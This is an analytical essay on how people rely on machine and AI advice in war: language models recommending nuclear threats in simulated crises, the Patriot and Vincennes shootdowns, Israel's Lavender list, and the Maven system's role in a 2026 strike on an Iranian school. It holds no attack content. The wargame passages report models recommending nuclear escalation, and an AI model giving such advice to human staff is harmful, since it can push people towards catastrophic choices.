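That result is useful for a clerk's assistant or a search tool, but it falls far short of showing better decisions in a crisis, because an officer can know the manual by heart and still misjudge an enemy. The doctrine in both projects is also public, so an opponent could train a model on the same pages to predict what an adviser that follows it would recommend. Lamparth and colleagues doubted that even classified military data would remove the differences they found, because further training makes some choices more likely but guarantees none of them.

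### From a model's answer to a staff's decision

Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. In that role, the models matter because of how their advice changes what people do.

Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of crises, a staff working alone would make one in 5%, and the two judge independently. If the staff defers to the model in a tenth of their disagreements, it will make threats in 6.5% of crises. If it defers in half of them, it will make threats in 12.5%. If it defers only when the model is more cautious, it will make them in 1%. The same model could therefore more than double the number of threats or cut it by four-fifths, depending on when the staff defers, and testing the model alone would not show which.

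An AI's recommendation can affect a decision even if the staff doesn't accept it outright. A staff that rejects a model's suggestion to threaten nuclear use may find a conventional strike moderate by comparison. It may also spend its time debating the model's options and never think of others. But an alarming suggestion could instead make people more careful.

Lamparth and colleagues' wargame could measure these effects with little change. Some expert teams would play unaided, and others would get a model's advice, drawn at random from its cautious and aggressive answers to the same prompt. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University, shows that including officers and a model in the same game is practical. It describes a game in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. Using the model as their adviser instead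 would show how often experienced officers notice that its advice is bad.

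## Investigations of the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

Wargames and exercises cannot show how people treat a machine's output when a mistake will kill someone, but official inquiries into three shootdowns give some evidence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews using the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner. Neither system was AI in the modern sense, since both followed rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data. The inquiries therefore provide no evidence of how often a modern model errs, but they record in detail what trained crews did with the information a machine gave them.

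### A Tornado classified as a missile

Patriot's software classifies each object its radar tracks, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry's findings, gives this sequence:

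1. The pilot began to descend towards the airfield. The flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them.
2. The battery sent the target an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. No answer came.
3. The crew had about one minute to decide. Their rules of engagement let them fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they fired.
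4. The interceptor hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men on board.

The classification was wrong partly because the criteria were too broad. Programmers had written them to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, but the board thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq. This is the rule-based equivalent of a training mismatch. The Tornado's IFF had also failed, probably because of a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the classification. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery did not have the codes for it.

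The board found that the crew were fully trained, but had been taught to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and had not taught them to identify false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew also could not see the wider air picture, which could have corrected the system's classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery.

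This may have been automation bias, but the board's summary does not show how often such symbols were right in Iraq. Waiting would have been dangerous if the symbol had been right, and the crew could not have known how loose the criteria were. It is clearer that the Army had trained them to trust the system without teaching them to recognize when they should not.

### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

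After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any further shot. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The software could still decide to engage a target, but nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's later work on its operators' vigilance.

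On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error later traced to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or had forgotten that the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker, which found the F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

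US Central Command's investigation instead found that two Patriot batteries had misidentified the jet itself as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to the news report *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary did not explain why. The two accounts call for different training. Operators might learn to distinguish a jet from a missile by its speed and path, but if the track was a phantom, they needed to know that the radar could produce a convincing target where there was nothing.

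In Hawley's account, the system fired without anyone accepting a recommendation to shoot. Commanders had added a step to give people more control, but that step set off the launch because the officer was wrong about the system's settings. A clear warning on the screen might have corrected the misunderstanding, but more scepticism about missile tracks would not have.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and says the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. His account is hard to reconcile with Central Command's finding that soldiers broke procedure, and the published accounts don't give enough detail to resolve the disagreement.

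The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request permission, so in Hawley's view this removed Patriot from combat. Within two weeks, the American forces had gone from trusting the system too readily to hardly using it. The new rule made sense only if another wrong shot was a greater danger than another Iraqi missile. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

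### How the Army prepared its crews

The two shootdowns combined faults in the machine with gaps in preparation, and it helps to set them apart.

| | Tornado | F/A-18 (Hawley's account) |
|---|---|---|
| What the software got wrong | Classified a descending jet as an anti-radiation missile | Reported a ballistic missile that did not exist |
| What the people were unprepared for | Recognising a false alarm | A launcher firing as soon as it was ready |
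| What started the launch | The crew's decision | An order that the officer did not intend as permission to fire |

Narrower criteria alone would have saved the Tornado, and training the crew to wait and check would probably have been enough too. So it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the accident was the machine's fault.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, also blamed several problems. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The panel recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software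 and displays as well as the training.

Hawley traces the mismatch to Patriot's origins. A contractor's engineer told him that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war a mistaken shot would be a minor concern. Patriot had to work in crowded airspace near the ground. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use the automatic mode. Crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army was very pleased with it afterward, though there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

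By Hawley's account, the Army then cut training and staffed Patriot with less experienced crews, on the common assumption that a more automated system needs less human skill. He argues that it needs more, because operators who only supervise a machine get little practice at the job itself, yet must understand the machine well enough to step in on the rare occasions when it fails. After the shootdowns, a general asked the laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army's own board criticised training that emphasised "rote drills". A crew can pass such a drill by pressing the right buttons in the right order, without learning what to do when a symbol on the display is wrong.

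Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 working paper, so he has an interest in showing that he was right. But the British board and the Defense Science Board independently reported that the Army had trained operators to trust the system. Hawley also limits his claim to foresight, writing that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error that will occur but are very poor at predicting when or how many.

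In the laboratory, students who had practised with an alarm that sometimes failed missed fewer later failures. Some of the Army's remedies were similar. It added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley and two colleagues set out a fuller approach in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006), and *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop course that Army researchers later developed and validated for less experienced crews. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were not substantially longer and that operators still changed jobs before they became proficient. Similar incidents continued to occur in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley also thought operators needed to learn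 when to leave the machine alone instead of approving every shot, because those who interfere too much could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down with some 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

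| Time (GMT) | Distance, nautical miles | What Aegis recorded | What happened on the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | New track, IFF Mode III, code 6760 | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | An operator reported a Mode II signal and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | The ship announced that it would fire at 20 miles; one officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft |
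| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 feet | Captain Rogers held fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, an operator began to report a descent |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet | The ship fired |

Military and civilian aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The crew had intelligence that linked Mode II code 1100 with Iranian F-14 fighters. Aegis never associated a Mode II signal with the airliner, but the operator saw one on a separate IFF display. That display received signals from one patch of sky, which did not automatically move with the aircraft the operator had selected. The operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the display was still receiving signals from near the airport as the airliner flew away. Fogarty concluded that the signal could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, carried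 unusually far by the weather that day.

Somebody then put the label "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain. Those screens could not show an aircraft's current altitude, which appeared only in a small readout on individual consoles. The mistaken identity was therefore easier to see than the altitude readings that would have contradicted the reported descent. The captain did not normally use his own readout because he considered his operators better at it, and he was also directing the gun battle. His chief air-defence adviser had a readout in front of him but relied on the operators' reports.

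Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led the operator who reported the descent to fit the data to an attack he already expected. They called this "scenario fulfilment", the failing that Arkin later hoped robots would avoid. Fogarty also allowed that the operator might simply have confused distance with altitude, or called out distances that others took for altitudes. Either mistake would have made the aircraft seem to descend as it approached.

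Some of the other evidence against the airliner was weak too. The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings, but these did not make clear which aircraft they addressed, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency during the climb. The crew also found it suspicious that the airliner was about three miles off the centre of its air corridor. The corridor was 20 miles wide, but the ship's screen showed it as a single line.

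The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft without Aegis. Their captain judged that it was not a threat, and one of the crew recalled identifying it as a regular passenger flight. This shows that a crew could have the available information and not conclude that the aircraft was attacking. But the airliner was not heading for the Sides, which was not fighting gunboats at the time, so its crew were in less danger if they were wrong.

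The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered, which the tapes of the Aegis data cannot settle. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, reasoning that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and that the crew would have assumed it was hostile even without the F-14 label.

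### Army trust and Navy scepticism

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology use the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis to argue that organisations shape how much people rely on machines. The two systems have similar levels of automation, and both can either suggest targets for a person to engage or fire by themselves unless someone intervenes. The Army leaned towards relying on the machine, making automatic engagement Patriot's default and training crews to trust it. The Navy relied more on people, so it had several qualified sailors work on identifying each track and stressed in training that equipment could fail. Both approaches led to mistaken shootdowns.

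The general claim is plausible, and Patriot's history supports it. The Army first told crews to avoid the automatic mode and later told them to rely on it. The comparison with the Navy is weaker evidence, because much else differed besides doctrine and training.

| | Patriot and the Tornado | Aegis and Flight 655 |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's output | Wrong classification | Correct altitude and track, no aircraft type |
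| Expected threat | Missiles | Aircraft and gunboats |
| Time to decide | About one minute | Under four minutes from the captain's first awareness of a possible threat |
| People | An isolated battery | A large team with other ships in contact |
| Other fighting | Watching for missiles | A gun battle at close range |

The first row weakens the comparison most, because the Patriot crew received a false warning while the Aegis crew received accurate data. Nobody knows whether a Navy-trained crew would have questioned a symbol showing a missile one minute away, or whether an Army-trained crew would have misread an altitude.

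The Navy's investigation does not support the claim by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, or the West Point cadet study's treatment of the Vincennes as a case of people rejecting a correct machine. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, and that no sensor clearly ruled out an F-14. The Mode III code fitted an airliner but proved little, since Iranian military aircraft used that mode too. Aegis made no recommendation for the crew to reject. The crew took one electronic reading at face value, attached it to the wrong aircraft, and then overlooked another reading that was correct. Neither "automation bias" nor "algorithm aversion" describes the whole sequence.

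The evidence for the Navy's scepticism is also less clear than it looks. It includes a 1991 training manual, which the Navy may have written with the Vincennes shootdown three years earlier in mind. The manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction, but adds that when time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", advice that could have led a sailor to shoot down the Tornado.

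The Vincennes's crew was also a poor example of the preparation the Navy intended. The ship had deployed early and missed two exercises designed for the Gulf. The officer who coordinated its air defence had not completed the qualification for that post, and the captain had given much of the job to an adviser who also had to handle radio reports. Fogarty still judged the ship adequately trained, but he recommended more practice at identifying airliners in a war zone. Researchers could test the theory fairly by giving Army and Navy crews the same tracks in a simulator, some classified correctly and some falsely, and varying the crews' training and instructions separately.

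### From one accident to a rate

Inquiries are good at reconstructing a causal chain, particularly when they have recordings. Several of the Vincennes's crew remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired. The tapes showed that it passed that height half a minute after the missile hit it, as it fell into the sea. The crew's mistake had already reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first announced that the aircraft had been diving outside its corridor. Without the tapes, an inquiry relying on honest witnesses might have reached the same false conclusion.

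Investigators could not recover what the captain and his adviser had called up on their consoles, and the Defense Science Board warned that data on the Patriot incidents were often not enough to establish exact causes.

A larger problem is that investigators study cases because they went wrong. *Meaning-less Human Control* groups the Vincennes and Patriot cases with the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. These cases can reveal recurring faults, but they cannot show how often similar crews and machines decided correctly, because nobody investigates when a crew correctly ignores a false alarm.

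Patriot crews probably rejected some false tracks in 2003. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes a CBS account of operators who saw spurious missiles on their screens and wondered whether the targets were real. If two false tracks led to launches, crews would have stopped 99% of the machine's errors had there been 200 false tracks, but only half had there been four. The two inquiries would have looked the same in either case.

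Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi missiles, at least eight of them successfully, and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. Both figures are correct, and they differ so much because enemy missiles were rare, like the launchers in the truck example. Two accidents are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. By the usual statistical standards, they are compatible with a long-run average of 0.25 to 7 accidents in a war like this one.

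Fogarty reported that American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times in the month before the Vincennes shootdown. Iranian military aircraft received 125 of those challenges and commercial aircraft only two. A crew that had challenged an aircraft therefore had good reason to suspect that it was military. But more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week, and a regular one was due to leave Bandar Abbas that morning.

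## Reports from the wars in Gaza and Iran

Fogarty could check the Vincennes crew's memories against the ship's data tapes. Neither Israel nor the United States has published comparable records for the AI systems it used in Gaza or against Iran. Most of what the public knows about these systems comes from journalists, who got much of it from unnamed officers and officials.

### Lavender and its 37,000 names

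In April 2024, +972, a magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to list suspected militants in Gaza. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants, and a high score made someone a potential target. The list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names at one point, and the data behind the scores included some civil defence workers, who are rescuers rather than fighters.

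According to an extract in Longreads (2024), officers could adopt the list without checking why the program had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each name just to make sure it belonged to a man. The army reportedly knew that the program was wrong in about 10% of cases.

The account rests on six unnamed intelligence sources. The Conversation notes that the Guardian's report drew on the same sources, so the two articles do not independently confirm each other. Fortune could not verify the claims. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. But Nover pointed out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender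 exists.

The system's existence is therefore well established, but the 10% and 20-second figures are not. The military and the sources may be describing different things, since a rule can require an independent examination that officers in practice finish in 20 seconds. Time-stamped records would show how long the approvals took.

### What a 10% error rate means

IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reports that internal checks found at least 10% of Lavender's targets had no apparent association with Hamas. If the sources are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list should not have been there. This figure does not include militants whom Lavender missed.

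The 10% error rate applies to the whole list only if the names the army checked were typical. If the checkers mostly looked at people with very high scores, the rest of the list probably contained more errors. Even if officers had checked 300 names at random and found 30 errors, the number of people wrongly listed could plausibly be anywhere from 2,600 to 5,200.

The number of people killed by mistake could be lower than 3,700, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. It could also be higher, because the army usually attacked people at home at night with their families present, according to the sources.

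Checking that a target is male removes few mistakes. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 names are wrong and ten of those belong to women. Officers who remove the women still approve 90 wrong names out of 990, so the joint decision has an error rate of 9.1%, compared with 10% for the program alone.

In defense of the practice, one intelligence officer told +972 that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target", and that a suspected junior militant did not justify the manpower, according to Common Dreams. The hours required cast doubt on this. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Checking them for ten minutes each takes about 6,200 hours, which 20 officers working eight-hour shifts could finish in under six weeks. If the longer check caught half of the errors, removing each wrongly listed person would take a little over three hours of work.

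The Patriot crew had one minute to decide because a missile seemed to be coming at them. A man asleep at home seldom poses such an immediate threat. The best argument for haste is that he may move before an officer has finished checking, but officers were rushed mainly because the list of targets was long.

Even if human analysts are wrong just as often as the program, the program makes more mistakes because it lists more people. At the same error rate, analysts who listed 1,000 people by hand would have wrongly listed 100. A program that lists 37 times as many people would wrongly list 37 times as many.

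Of the four faults in the truck example, the sources' account best supports a weak model, at least for a purpose where a mistake kills people. The model may have been weak partly because its data included civil defence workers. The account gives little reason to blame the officers' training or expectations, because the officers reportedly knew the error rate and their superiors had approved the practice anyway. The main failure was the army's decision not to use its officers' judgment. Israeli personnel who tried the replica of a targeting system were reluctant to approve its recommendations, but such reluctance can achieve little where the procedure doesn't let people act on it.

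### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Early death tolls varied, but later counts are nearly the same.

| Who counted | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, soon after the strike | 168 | No figure |
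| NPR, March | At least 165 | "Many" |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |

Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified all 157 people by name. The prosecutor's count of 156 dead included 26 teachers, seven parents and an unborn child. Boys had classes on the ground floor of the school, although many reports describe it as a girls' school, and the prosecutor counted more boys than girls among the dead.

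The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. The military opened a formal investigation in March. Michigan Public (2026) reported that month that an unnamed American official had told NPR a preliminary assessment found the US at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The UN mission concluded that an American airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime.

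As of 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The public knows about them only from leaks.

### The case for blaming people and old data

The school building had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which American records listed as a naval facility. The New York Times (2026) reported that the building was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Satellite pictures showed that the watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field, and walls painted blue and pink. People briefed on the preliminary findings told the newspaper that when Central Command received the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding, it still labelled the building a military target.

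The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that at least one analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, using a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late.

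*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said the compound was probably a "deliberate" target, taken from a list that Central Command had built over decades. AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers should have looked at the site again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they would normally have asked for software that compares satellite pictures in detail, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

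Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school had a local business listing and a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils.

The strongest evidence for this view is how long the error lasted. For years analysts were under no pressure to strike Minab, and they still did not correct the database entry when they reviewed it. A slower campaign using the same entry might well have hit the school too.

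### The case for blaming the pace

American planners relied on the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that grew out of Project Maven. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone pictures and electronic communications into a single view of the battlefield. The system also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and drafted courses of action, much as the tools in the DASH exercises did. By September 2026, more than 100,000 people were using it, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

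The United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Defense One (2026) argued that Maven had let targeting move faster than people could validate its steps. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report from September, which drew on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to that account, military records still labelled the Minab school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven included it in its recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted these recommendations too much. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

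A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but analysts had prepared many of them long before, so that figure doesn't measure how much attention each one got. The pace does affect the final review. If 50 reviewers work 12 hours each, they have 600 hours in all, which allows six hours per target for 100 targets and 36 minutes per target for 1,000. Halving the number of reviewers would cut the time per target as much as doubling the number of targets, so the staff cuts may have caused some of the harm that critics attribute to AI.

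A larger campaign also hits more outdated targets, even if reviewers work equally well. If one entry in 200 on a target list is out of date and reviewers catch none of these errors, 1,000 strikes will hit about five outdated targets. The campaign against Iran reached 13,000 targets in its first month, which would mean about 65 at the same rate.

### What probably went wrong in Minab

The two explanations are compatible. Old data made the school a target, and haste and a shortage of reviewers made it less likely that anyone would notice the error. The leaks support this reading, but they do not show how much longer a review would have needed to be to catch it. On this evidence, the decision to move so fast was still the commanders', because software that can list 1,000 targets in minutes does not require them to strike every target on the first day.

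The accounts disagree about what the AI did. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents. Six months after Albergotti's account, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Bloomberg's report weakens the claim that AI was not involved, but not the claim that the error began in a human-run database.

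Even an excellent model would probably have recommended the school if it relied on a database that called the school a military base, so a weak model is not the best explanation. The DASH tools that ignored the weather had a similar problem, though the crews could see the cloud for themselves. For reviewers with the same outdated entry on their screens, Maven's recommendation repeated evidence they already had. Anyone who took it as confirmation made the mistake that Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect.

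Of the four faults, the leaks best support a mismatch between what users expected of the machine and what it did. The most specific evidence is second-hand. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. If both statements are accurate, some reviewers thought the software was doing a check that its maker had never promised.

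The opposite error may also have occurred. *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, cites a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on targets was outdated. Press TV has an interest in the story, though O'Connor also lists ignored warnings among the causes reported by American media. If the warnings were automatic and correct, people overruled a machine that was right. But if many entries carried warnings, as they might in such an old database, commanders may have learned to click past them. The published reports do not show which happened.

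### Changes to Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. The military has also added more publicly available information and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official databases itself.

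These changes address the right problem, but they could encourage reviewers to treat unflagged targets as cleared. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are out of date and reviewers working alone catch six, leaving four. A feature that flags eight leaves only two, even if reviewers stop checking the rest. If it flags only five and they stop checking, five remain, one more than without the feature. The Berlin students who had never seen their alarm fail overlooked faults in this way. Central Command therefore needs to know how many outdated entries the new feature misses, and could find out by planting some.

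### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year because of a false intelligence report (summarised by AFP in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). The intelligence indicated that the ship was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. American forces prepared to intercept it, but officials called off the operation after determining that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

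CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment. The public does not know which chatbot the analyst used, what the analyst asked it, or whether the chatbot worked from a shipping document, a photograph or something else. The public also does not know what training the analyst had, what the ship was really carrying, or who found the error and how.

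Without these facts, the incident is compatible with any of the four faults.

| Fault | What investigators would have to find |
|---|---|
| A weak model | The chatbot also misidentifies ordinary cargo from clear documents |
| A model trained for other conditions | It does well on ordinary cargo but fails on specialised parts or unusual paperwork |
| An undertrained user | The analyst had never learned how to check such an answer |
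| A user whose expectations do not fit the machine | The analyst believed that the chatbot was consulting a verified database when it was guessing |

Investigators could begin by giving the same chatbot the same material several times. If its answers varied, as the models' answers did in Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, the analyst could have discovered the problem by asking again. If it gave the same wrong answer each time, the analyst would have needed another source, such as an engineer who knew the parts.

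The source's remark about a war is one person's judgment, and boarding the ship might not have led to war. But the incident shows how a chatbot's mistake can spread through a chain of command. An analyst who reads a chatbot's answer knows that a machine wrote it, but once the answer is in an intelligence report, a commander may see only an analyst's conclusion. If nobody mentioned the chatbot, the commander could not have adjusted for its reliability, and it would be wrong to accuse the commander of automation bias.

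The incident is also a partial success, because someone caught the error before the boarding. It would be useful to know whether a routine check caught it or someone happened to have doubts, since a routine check would probably catch the next such error too.

### Aircraft that AI is said to have saved

American officials credit AI with benefits in the same war. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports what Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May 2026 about a tool that warns aircrews of Iranian threats. National intelligence about the threats is top secret, and people would have needed 20 to 30 minutes to get it to a cockpit or a drone's control station. Conley said a small team used AI to convert the information to a lower classification and deliver it in two to three seconds. People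 supervised the process without handling each message.

A faster warning could save an aircraft. A drone flying at 200 knots covers about 67 nautical miles in 20 minutes, but only some 300 metres in three seconds. If a warning about a missile battery takes 20 minutes to arrive, the drone may already have passed over it.

Conley said his command had data indicating the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in 60 days, but Seck's article gives no figures. By then, hostile fire had brought down two American aircraft over Iran. Analysts would have to estimate how many more Iran would have shot down without the tool. They could not compare losses with those from earlier in the war, because the command had used the tool since the first day. They could instead compare flights that received the fast warnings with similar flights that did not, and publish at least the totals.

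Even if the claim is entirely true, it cannot be weighed against Minab to judge AI in war generally. The tool passed threat information to a crew, who then decided what to do. If it sends a false warning, the crew may fly a longer route or miss a target, whereas a false recommendation from a targeting system can lead to a strike that kills a school full of children. Failing to pass on a real threat would be a more serious error for Conley's tool, especially if crews had come to assume they were safe whenever it sent no warning.

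Other claimed benefits concern speed. Cooper said that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The number of strikes makes the claim about speed credible, but speed does not show that the decisions were smarter. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November.

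### Errors that nobody hears about

Journalists seldom report that an officer correctly approved or rejected a target. They report failures, and only those that somebody discovers. This selection effect also limits accident inquiries, but it is stronger here because often no official inquiry publishes anything.

Suppose the public knows of six or seven mistaken strikes in a campaign of 13,000. The actual number could be 13 (0.1% of strikes) if half of the mistakes became known, or it could equally be 130 (1%) if only one in 20 did.

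Errors are more likely to become known when the harm is easy to see. The school in Minab had a website, and more than 150 people died there, leaving grieving parents. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a much smaller case from the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor who lost an arm told NPR that he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. The public learned of Maven's part in the attack only in 2026, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

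If the survivor's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people made the fatal mistake about who was inside. A record that counted only wrong detections would list this case as a success.

Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm. The article's headline goes further and links Maven's introduction to increased harm. The number of strikes Maven supported remains classified, and comparing periods cannot separate its effect from those of other changes in the campaign. The findings are a reason to doubt claims that AI made the strikes safer, but they do not show that AI caused the additional deaths.

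Officials also choose what to disclose. Airwars recounts that Central Command's chief technology officer openly credited machine learning with helping to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, the first that the US military publicly linked to Maven. The Pentagon acknowledged a civilian casualty from those strikes only later, in a quietly released review. The six unnamed sources who spoke about Lavender may also be atypical of its users, because officers troubled by a system have more reason to call a journalist than officers who think it works well.

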